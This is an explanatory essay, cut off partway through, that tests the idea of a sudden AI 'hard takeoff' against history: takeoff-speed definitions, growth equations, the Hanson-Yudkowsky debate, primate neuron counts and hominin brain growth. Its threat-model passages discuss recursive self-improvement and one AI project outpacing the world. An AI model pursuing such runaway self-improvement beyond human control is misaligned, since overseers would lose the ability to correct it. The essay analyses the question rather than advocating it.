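# Hard takeoff and the historical record: what brain evolution, economic growth and computing show about sudden rises in intelligence

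## What a hard takeoff is and how history could test it

An AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff happens too quickly for society to react, which most writers take to mean days to months. A soft takeoff takes years or decades and produces many useful intermediate systems along the way. Nobody has a completed takeoff to study, so people who argue about which kind to expect look for evidence in history, and they often cite the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and works in much the same way. Yet chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while humans run power grids and have walked on the Moon. If such a modest difference in brains produces such a large difference in power, a modest improvement to a machine might do the same, and quickly.

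Others read the same history as a slow accumulation, or doubt that it applies to machines at all. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because writers use "fast" and "sudden" to describe different quantities.

### How fast is hard?

The best-known scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which measures the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises his scale as slow for decades to centuries, moderate for months to years, and fast for minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead count anything from days to months as fast and years or decades as slow, and the wiki article *AI Takeoff* also counts a takeoff lasting months as hard. Bostrom's "moderate" band therefore falls on both sides of the usual border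 between hard and soft.

One current forecast falls close to that border. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects 1.5 years at full speed between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom would call that a moderate takeoff, and most others would call it a very short soft one. The forecast starts from automated coding, which an AI could achieve without human-level ability in everything.

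In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth instead. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by recent standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, a doubling takes 23 years.

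*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses an example to show how quick a slow takeoff could be. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year. The economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then grows from two units (one human, one AI) to four (one human, three AI) in a year. Four years before that point, AI output was only 1/81 of human output. With ordinary human growth included, the total also doubled over those four years. A four-year doubling therefore came before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet within five years AI has gone from about 1% of human output to three times human output. If AI output more than triples each year, the takeoff counts as fast.

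The same events can be classified in opposite ways by Bostrom's measure and Christiano's. Sarma and colleagues point out that ability could surge inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the result, in which case takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure while world output hardly moved. Christiano thinks this unlikely. He expects AI to speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, with companies putting each version to use. Sarma and colleagues also describe a view that conflicts with both, which they call the persistent bottleneck. On this view, a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence, because returns diminish or because hardware and data limit progress.

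### Three meanings of "abrupt"

A change can be steep in the input, meaning that a small increase in brain tissue, computing power or research effort brings a large increase in ability. It can be fast, meaning that it takes little calendar time. It can also be sudden in outcome, meaning that power or wealth shifts all at once, even if ability grew gradually beforehand.

Learning to drive shows how the three can differ. Suppose someone takes a weekly lesson for eight months, and each lesson adds about as much skill as the one before. Her ability does not rise steeply with the input, and eight months is not fast. But her power jumps on the day she passes the test, because she may then drive alone anywhere in the country. An observer who knew only where her car had been would wrongly infer a leap in skill. We could make the same mistake when comparing humans with chimpanzees, because the difference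 in power is what stands out.

The first nuclear reactor was abrupt in a different way. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts its start-up in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If the factor is below one, the reaction cannot sustain itself. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and then flattened. After they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the factor was 1.0006 and the neutron level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

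A small change in the pile's input therefore produced a very large change in its output. People could still control the reaction, but only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the neutron multiplication factor had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, and he is right not to. The pile does show, more narrowly, that the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how steeply output responds to input.

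Growth can also be fast without a jump. In this debate, a discontinuity usually means a single step that adds as much to a measured trend as many years of earlier progress. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the next. The essay reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that forecasts fast progress without a discontinuity. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

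Bostrom's scale classifies takeoffs by speed, while Christiano's concerns outcome and compares growth with earlier growth, so it can be tested against the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies it by looking for periods when world output doubled in some number of years, having never before doubled within four times as many. It finds two such periods. In the thousand years after 4000 BC, output doubled, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The other period most likely fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, when output doubled in 6,000 years and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

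The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. Meanwhile, a doubling over a thousand years is growth of 0.07% a year, which no farmer alive at the time could have noticed. Estimates of output that far back are sparse, so the finding deserves little weight. But it does show that whether a period counts as abrupt depends heavily on whether we compare it with everything that came before or with what people could notice as they lived through it.

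### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers most of the growth curves in this debate. Let I stand for the level of intelligence, or of technology or output, and t for time:

dI/dt = k·I^p

The left side is the rate at which I rises. The constant k scales that rate, and the exponent p sets how strongly it depends on the current level of I. When I doubles, the rate of growth goes up by a factor of 1.4 if p is 0.5, by 2 if p is 1, and by 2.8 if p is 1.5.

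If p equals 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. The percentage growth rate stays constant, and every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage rate rises as I grows, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

If I starts at 1 and k = 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, e^t for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5.

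| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The hyperbola's first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, and each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into exactly 2 units, so the hyperbola reaches infinity at that point.

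In the row for time 1, halfway to the end, the hyperbola is at 4 and the exponential is at 2.7. Errors in estimates of ancient populations could easily hide that gap, which makes the two curves hard to tell apart in historical data. On a logarithmic scale an exponential is a straight line, and *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) suggests treating an upward bend away from that line as a possible sign of an approaching singularity. A bend is weak evidence by itself, because a single switch from one exponential rate to a higher one also produces it.

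Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same equation and treats the vertical line as a date before which something left out of the model, perhaps a physical ceiling, must limit growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Their curve ran to infinity on 13 November 2026, but the population was still finite a month before that date.

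Ord also points out that improvement comes in rounds, which the smooth equation leaves out. Someone or something must design, build and test each new system before it can help with the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the value of I stays finite however large the gains, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

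Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero length, as in a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers do the research that doubles the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The time needed to make real chips and complete real training runs cannot shrink to zero. For a historical case, it is therefore much more useful to ask whether growth accelerated and for how long than to ask when a fitted curve reaches infinity.

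The value of p depends on how effort and difficulty change as the system improves. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, gives his formula: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). If people supply constant effort and the difficulty stays fixed, I grows linearly. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of effort. If that effort grows in proportion to I and difficulty stays constant, p = 1. Hyperbolic growth requires difficulty to fall as the system improves, or effort to grow faster than I. If the remaining improvements get harder to find, p drops below 1, and the percentage growth rate of I falls over time.

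A feedback loop can also exist for a long time before it matters. *Superintelligence 6* imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall around human level, partly because a machine of that ability could buy more hardware and read the whole internet. A commenter on the summary objected that developers would use up such easy gains before reaching human level. The objection has held up well, at least about reading, because developers trained language models on much of the public web while the models were still far below human ability at most tasks.

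### Where the argument came from

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked the idea to the word "Singularity" and predicted when it would happen.

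Good called the explosion unquestionable, but his argument depends on how much a gain in intelligence improves the systems that its possessor can design, which he did not specify. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of those systems.

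The dispute over that quantity took its present form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson argued from past growth that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that no more than three bursts of this mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

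Hanson chose Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools. He then led a skilled team that built them, and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one had a good chance. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

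Yudkowsky, reasoning from how minds work, replied that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. By that measure, he argued, Engelbart's loop was weak, because a better text editor speeds up part of a programmer's day but doesn't change the programmer's brain. The 2013 report extends the point to civilisation as a whole. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could reinvest in the equivalents, in which case human growth rates would be a poor guide to what it would do.

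This is a strong reply to the Engelbart example but a weaker one to Hanson's broader point, because an AI that can rewrite itself may still depend on thousands of insights from elsewhere. The two men were also closer than the debate's reputation suggests. Yudkowsky credits Hanson with predicting an economy that doubles in a month to a year. They disagreed about whether the whole world would speed up together or one project would leave it behind.

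Yudkowsky proposed that, instead of trading analogies, each side write down its curve of returns on cognitive investment and state which historical observations would refute it. On the most pessimistic curve, which is the easiest to test, each equal step in performance requires exponentially more computing, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one. If evolution followed this curve, each further gain in the ability of human ancestors should have taken far longer than the last. Yudkowsky thinks the fossil record already counts against this, though he admits that he is drastically oversimplifying. Checking it requires a measure of ability that is independent of brain size, and researchers can test ability directly only in living primates.

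## Brain size and ability across living primates

To find out how ability rises with brain size, researchers have to measure both the brain and the abilities of each species. Brain weight is easy to measure but misleading, since elephants and whales have much heavier brains than humans. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure of the brain before they can ask whether ability rises steeply with it.

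### Counting neurons

Neurons, the cells that process the brain's signals, are the obvious candidate. For years the usual figure for the human brain was 100 billion neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls that when her laboratory asked senior neuroscientists about this figure in 2007, most thought it was well established, but none could name a source.

The standard way to count brain cells was stereology, in which researchers cut hardened tissue into thin slices, stain it, count the cells in a carefully chosen sample and use that count to estimate the total. This works well in uniform tissue, but a whole brain is large and its cells are unevenly spread. *Lessons from Making Brain Soup*, in Scientific American, explains how Herculano-Houzel removed the unevenness by dissolving the brain. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei gives the number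 of cells.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe how they count a brain's neurons. They harden the brain in a formaldehyde solution, cut it into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves the nuclei whole. Then they add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, and count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope. If 100 nanolitres contain 100 nuclei, a litre contains a billion. To find what share of the nuclei belong to neurons, they add an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons and check at least 500 nuclei. If 300 of the 500 carry the antibody, the litre contains nuclei from 600 million neurons.

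Using this method, Azevedo and colleagues reported in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (2009) that adult men have an average of 86.1 billion neurons. Only 19% of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part that carries out much of perception, planning and reasoning. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the brain whose neurons are very small and tightly packed.

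The average of 86 billion neurons comes from four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that this sample is compatible with a true male average of 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find, from five elderly women, averaged 67 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original figure. The dispute matters little for comparisons between species, because even 67 billion is more than twice the estimate for a chimpanzee.

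### A primate brain of the expected kind

Brain mass increases more steeply with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. If N is the number of neurons, brain mass is roughly proportional to N^1.55 in rodents and N^1.06 in primates. Rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, compared with about 11 times for a primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species and found the same pattern in the cortex, with an exponent of 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in all the other mammals examined.

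The difference becomes enormous in large brains. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh 35 kg. The difference also helps explain why some animals behave in more complex ways than others with larger brains. The capuchin, a small and inventive South American monkey, has a 52 g brain, while the capybara, a giant rodent with much simpler behavior, has a 75 g brain. But the capuchin has 3.7 billion neurons and the capybara only 1.6 billion.

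The human brain has about as many neurons as the primate rule predicts. Herculano-Houzel fitted the rule without human data, and it gives 93 billion neurons for a 1.5 kg brain, only 8% above the actual count. The fit is worse for the brain's parts. Her rules predict 25 billion neurons in the cortex, and humans have 16 billion. She calls this slightly below expectations, but the shortfall is about a third. This counts against the view that humans are clever because their cortex has unusually many neurons for a primate brain of its size.

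The table below compares humans with other species. The totals for chimpanzees and gorillas are predictions from the primate rule in Herculano-Houzel's chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The macaque total appears in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) gives the cortical figures for macaques and gorillas. The elephant count is from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

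| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain (billions) | Neurons in cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin | 52 g | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80–100 g | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 28 (predicted) | – |
| Gorilla | about 500 g | 33 (predicted) | 8.9 (estimated) |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 | 16 |
| Minke whale | 2,700 g | 57 | 3.2 |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 | 5.6 |

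A chimpanzee has about 4.4 times as many neurons as a macaque, and a human has about 3.1 times as many as a chimpanzee. Herculano-Houzel similarly notes that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. The step up to humans was therefore proportionally no larger than the steps below it. If that step added far more ability than the earlier ones, then ability rose more steeply with neuron count near the human level, as the argument for a hard takeoff requires.

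### Which measure of the brain?

For a long time the favourite measure was the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. The idea is that a bigger body needs more brain to run it, and any surplus is available for thinking. In the version that the psychologist Harry Jerison introduced in 1973, the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 times the body mass in grams raised to the power of two-thirds. The expected brain mass for a 65 kg person is therefore about 194 g, so a brain of 1,350 g gives an EQ of about 7.

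Humans have the highest EQ of any mammal, but EQ is a poor guide to the abilities of lower-ranked species. Capuchins have a much higher EQ than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. EQ also depends on which animals are used to calculate the expected brain size. The human brain is seven or eight times as large as expected for a mammal and about three times as large as expected for a monkey or ape. In Herculano-Houzel's sample of primates, which includes lemur-like species, it is within 10% of the expected size, and gorillas are the unusual ones because their bodies are so large.

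Absolute brain size correctly ranks gorillas above capuchins in ability. It fails outside the primates, because a cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's. Neuron counts may separate cows from chimpanzees, but they would rank elephants above humans, because an elephant has three times as many neurons.

Almost all of the neurons in an elephant's brain, 97.5%, are in the cerebellum. The elephant has about 45 neurons there for each one in its cortex, while most mammals have about four. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk or help the elephant communicate with very low-pitched sounds. The elephant's cortex is twice as heavy as a human's but has only a third as many neurons.

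Leaving out the cerebellum is harder to justify than it looks. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that the cerebellum contributes to working memory, decision-making and understanding other people, as well as to movement. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure the elephant would rank well above humans, and after counting its neurons she and her colleagues favoured the cortex alone. They may well be right, but once researchers have chosen a measure partly because it puts humans first, the human lead is no longer much evidence for the measure.

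Whales are a harder test because their neuron counts are disputed. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex. That was more than in any mammal studied before, including humans. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, ranked the killer whale first. Herculano-Houzel's group, extrapolating from counts in hoofed mammals, which are related to whales, predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale.

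Variation between animals cannot explain a difference of more than tenfold. In 2025 Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tried to resolve the discrepancy by dissolving half the brain of a minke whale, a species for which stereologists had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They found 3.2 billion after doubling their count to cover both halves. They suspect that the earlier teams sampled too little of the cortex.

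The methods agree much better on primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives averages of 19 billion neurons for women and 23 billion for men, compared with 16 billion from dissolved brains. For macaques, the two methods give 2.8 and 1.7 billion. The problem therefore seems to be specific to whales. The lower whale count is more believable, since it comes from every part of the half-brain and fits the pattern in the whale's relatives. But it comes from only one animal, and the pilot whale figure of 3 billion is still a prediction. The team that made the count also has a theory of intelligence that the higher numbers would refute.

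Birds make it hard to rely on brain mass as a measure of ability. They have no layered cortex like a mammal's, but a region called the pallium does similar work, and parrots and songbirds have very densely packed neurons there. A large macaw's brain weighs roughly 20 g and a minke whale's weighs more than a hundred times as much, yet Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that the whale has about as many cortical neurons as macaws, macaques and baboons. Crows and ravens also have densely packed brains, and they solve problems that many mammals cannot.

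The number of neurons in the cortex, or in its equivalent in birds, is therefore the best of these measures, provided that the lower whale counts are right. This doesn't establish how well the number predicts ability, since some of the evidence about ability is anecdotal. Herculano-Houzel, for instance, supports the claim that monkeys are cleverer than cows by saying that this is "anecdotally evident" to anyone who watches them.

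### What the tests show

The finding about capuchins and gorillas comes from a 2007 meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues, who pooled laboratory experiments on nonhuman primates. In a typical experiment, called reversal learning, an animal learns that food is always under one of two objects. The experimenter then switches the food to the other object and measures how quickly the animal adapts. No species had taken every test, so the researchers combined the rankings from different experiments into an overall estimate of ability for each genus, the level of classification just above species. Absolute brain size predicted this estimate better than EQ did.

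Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched the scientific literature for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, tactical deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. They corrected for the fact that scientists have studied some species far more than others. Species that scored high on one of these measures tended to score high on the rest, and a single general factor accounted for over 65% of the variation. Species with larger brains also tended to score higher on this factor. Reports from the wild are a rough guide, but they agree with the laboratory results.

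The largest direct comparison is by MacLean and colleagues (2014), who gave the same two self-control tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, rodents and birds. In the first task, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the open end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the visible food. In the second, the animal found food several times in one container, watched an experimenter move the food to another, and had to search there. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

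Two years later Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to ravens, whose brains weigh about 14 g. The ravens succeeded on every trial, matching great apes. This is evidence against brain volume as a general measure of ability, though not against neuron counts. It also raises doubt about how well the task measures intelligence, because avoiding a transparent wall is only a small part of it.

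Among nonhuman primates, ability seems to rise fairly smoothly with brain size. Researchers usually compare scores with the logarithm of brain size, which treats every doubling as an equal step, and each doubling goes with some improvement. There is no obvious size at which monkeys or apes suddenly become much more capable.

We can't infer how steep the intelligence gradient is from the strength of these correlations alone. A correlation measures how closely species fit a line, while the gradient is the line's slope, so species could fit a nearly flat line perfectly or scatter widely around a very steep one.

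### Why scores cannot settle the slope

The steepness of the line also depends on how we score ability, and for most tests the scale is arbitrary. Suppose monkeys pass an easy task 90% of the time and apes 100%. The difference looks small only because no animal can score above 100%. On a harder task, the same monkeys might score 5% and the same apes 60%, which looks like a leap even though the animals haven't changed. Rankings are even less informative, because they show which animals did better but not by how much.

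The neuron counts for macaques (6.4 billion), chimpanzees (28 billion) and humans (86 billion) illustrate how much this matters. Three possible scales of ability would all put the species in the same order. The right-hand column shows how large the gap between chimpanzees and humans would be on each scale, compared with the gap between macaques and chimpanzees.

| Ability is proportional to | Chimpanzee–human gap ÷ macaque–chimpanzee gap |
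|---|---|
| The logarithm of the number of neurons | 0.8 |
| The number of neurons | 2.7 |
| A quantity that doubles with every 10 billion neurons | 70 |

The step to human is slightly smaller than the step to chimpanzee in the top row, and 70 times as large in the bottom row. A test that only ranks the three species is equally consistent with every row. To choose between the rows, we would need a scale whose units mean something outside the test, such as how long an animal takes to learn a skill or how much useful work it can do.

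Herculano-Houzel leans towards something like the bottom row. She argues that because neurons work in combination, ability might grow exponentially with their number and might even jump at some threshold. Tripling a large brain would then add much more ability than tripling a small one. This would support the argument for a hard takeoff, but it is a conjecture. The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast as neurons are added, but most are useless, and the neuron counts don't show that useful ones increase at the same rate. She also says that the differences in ability are difficult to quantify.

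Differences between people are another reason for caution about attributing human ability to neuron count alone. Walløe and colleagues describe stereological counts from 94 Danish adults with normal brains, whose neocortical neurons ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. The highest count was 2.2 times the lowest, while the average human has only about 1.8 times as many cortical neurons as a gorilla. Some of the spread is probably counting error, but even so, nobody supposes that the Dane with the most neurons was as far above the others in ability as people are above gorillas. Herculano-Houzel warns that variation within a species may work differently from variation between species. Extra neurons presumably help only if the brain can organise them and the animal has something worth learning. If so, the step from ape to human took more than an increase in neurons.

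Other apes may not have evolved biger brains because they could not eat enough to support them, so their smaller brains do not show that bigger ones bring little benefit. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day whatever the size of the brain, so a human brain needs roughly 516 kilocalories a day, and adding 60 billion neurons to an ape's brain would take another 360. Gorillas and orangutans already spend about eight hours a day finding and eating food, and by her calculation they could not feed any more neurons at their present body size.

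## Three million years of growing hominin brains

Hominins, the species on the human branch after its split from the chimpanzee branch, managed to feed bigger brains, and their skulls show roughly when. Brains rot, but a fossil braincase preserves the space the brain filled. Researchers measure that space from a cast or a CT scan, and each millilitre held about a gram of brain. Volume is only a proxy for the number of neurons, but the two would have risen nearly in proportion if extinct hominins followed the same rule as living primates.

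### The fossil series

Three million years ago *Australopithecus*, a group of upright-walking African hominins, had brains of about 450 millilitres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives 1,350 to 1,500 millilitres for *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. The averages in the table come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), and several of them are based on very few skulls.

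| Hominin | Approximate date (years ago) | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
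| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | – | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 | 426 | 1 |

Hominin brains grew from 450 ml to between 1,350 and 1,500 ml, or 1.6 to 1.7 doublings. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) fitted a single trend to 233 skulls spanning 3.19 million years. The trend works out to growth of about 4.2% per 100,000 years, or one doubling every 1.7 million years. At that rate, a one-litre brain would grow by about a hundredth of a millilitre per 25-year generation.

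Some hominins kept small brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall and made stone tools on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had one only slightly larger. Both lived at the same time as hominins with brains nearly three times as big, so the benefits of a bigger brain evidently did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

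The growth was also uneven. Gingerich grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years, because dating errors are typically about that large. Grouped this way, the skulls show that brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million, stayed roughly level until 0.7 million, and rose again until about 10,000 years ago. Nearly all the growth therefore happened in about 1.2 million years, at roughly 10% per 100,000 years.

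We can roughly compare the two bursts by taking brain volume as 450 ml before the first, 825 ml between them and 1,499 ml after the second. On these figures, brains grew by about 13% per 100,000 years in the earlier burst and 9% in the later one. In absolute terms, though, the later burst was faster, at 96 ml per 100,000 years against 75 ml. Whether brain growth accelerated depends partly on whether we measure it in percentages or millilitres.

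The result also depends on how finely we divide the record. Without grouping the skulls, Gingerich found mostly stasis, because each skull may be larger or smaller than the one before it. If we fit a single line to the whole series, the same skulls appear to show steady growth.

Evolution could have moved much faster than this. From the differences between skulls, Gingerich estimates that average brain size shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations in a single generation, almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. The long-run trend is more than a thousand times slower because most of these shifts cancelled out. If they had all been increases, brains could have tripled in about 70 generations. Grouping and smoothing the data removes much of the noise and lowers the estimate to 0.003 standard deviations, but even at that rate brains would have tripled in only about 90,000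 years.

### Gradual growth or jumps between species?

In 1977 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge denied that hominin brains had grown gradually. Under their theory of punctuated equilibrium, a species hardly changes for most of its existence, and change comes in brief episodes when a new species splits off. According to *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026), Gould and Eldredge claimed that nobody had found gradual change within any one hominin species, and that average brain size rose because larger-brained species did better than smaller-brained ones.

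Tattersall and his co-authors also argue that most increases in brain size came with new species. In East African skulls, they find no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, and then a leap when *Homo heidelbergensis* appears.

The most thorough test so far favours brain growth within species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, assembled 285 measurements of fossil braincases. Because researchers disagree about the hominin family tree, the team sampled 1,000 plausible trees and paired each with a version of the data that used different plausible values for uncertain dates, body masses and species labels.

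They then compared each skull's date with the average date of its species. If brains grew within species, later members of a species should have larger brains than earlier ones, whereas jumps between species should produce larger brains in species with later average dates. The team found clear growth within species and no significant trend between them after allowing for body mass. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size either.

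Brain size also increased faster within more recent species. The increase was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues think this fits a feedback loop, in which larger brains supported richer social life, culture or technology, which in turn favoured larger brains. Selection that strengthened for a reason outside this loop would produce the same pattern.

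Their body-mass data are limited because 184 of the skulls had no estimate of their own, so the team drew one for each at random from the range for its species. But a separate analysis by Du and colleagues, which Ben-Dor and Barkai describe, also attributes 64% to 88% of the trend to growth within lineages.

Part of the dispute is about how to classify the fossils. Skulls from Sangiran in Java, more than a million years old, have an average brain volume of 917 ml, and skulls from nearby Ngandong, about 110,000 years old, average 1,148 ml. If both groups are *Homo erectus*, brains grew by a quarter within one species, but if the Ngandong skulls are a separate species, as some researchers think, the difference is evidence for a jump. Püschel and colleagues tried several ways of classifying the fossils and got the same result each time, which makes their case stronger than one based on species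 averages.

Neither side describes a change that is sudden by the standards of a hard takeoff. A jump in the fossil record is growth too quick for the dates to resolve, and it could still have taken 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations.

### What kept brains growing

A trend lasting two million years is unusual, even if it is uneven. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 fossil sequences of other traits and lineages. Sustained change in one direction best described only 5% of them, or 13% with more sensitive methods. Such episodes are probably either rare or mostly too short to show up in sediments.

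Steady selection for intelligence is the obvious explanation for this growth. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested it on 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. They recorded the positions of 21 points on the outside of each braincase. They then grouped the skulls by species and date, and arranged the groups into two lines of descent, one ending in modern humans and the other in Neanderthals. Finally, they compared six patterns of change to find which fitted the data best.

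A random walk with no preferred direction was the best fit for the main change in braincase shape in our own lineage, with 96% of the statistical support, compared with under 4% for a steady trend. The best fit for braincase size was stasis, meaning fluctuation around a constant level.

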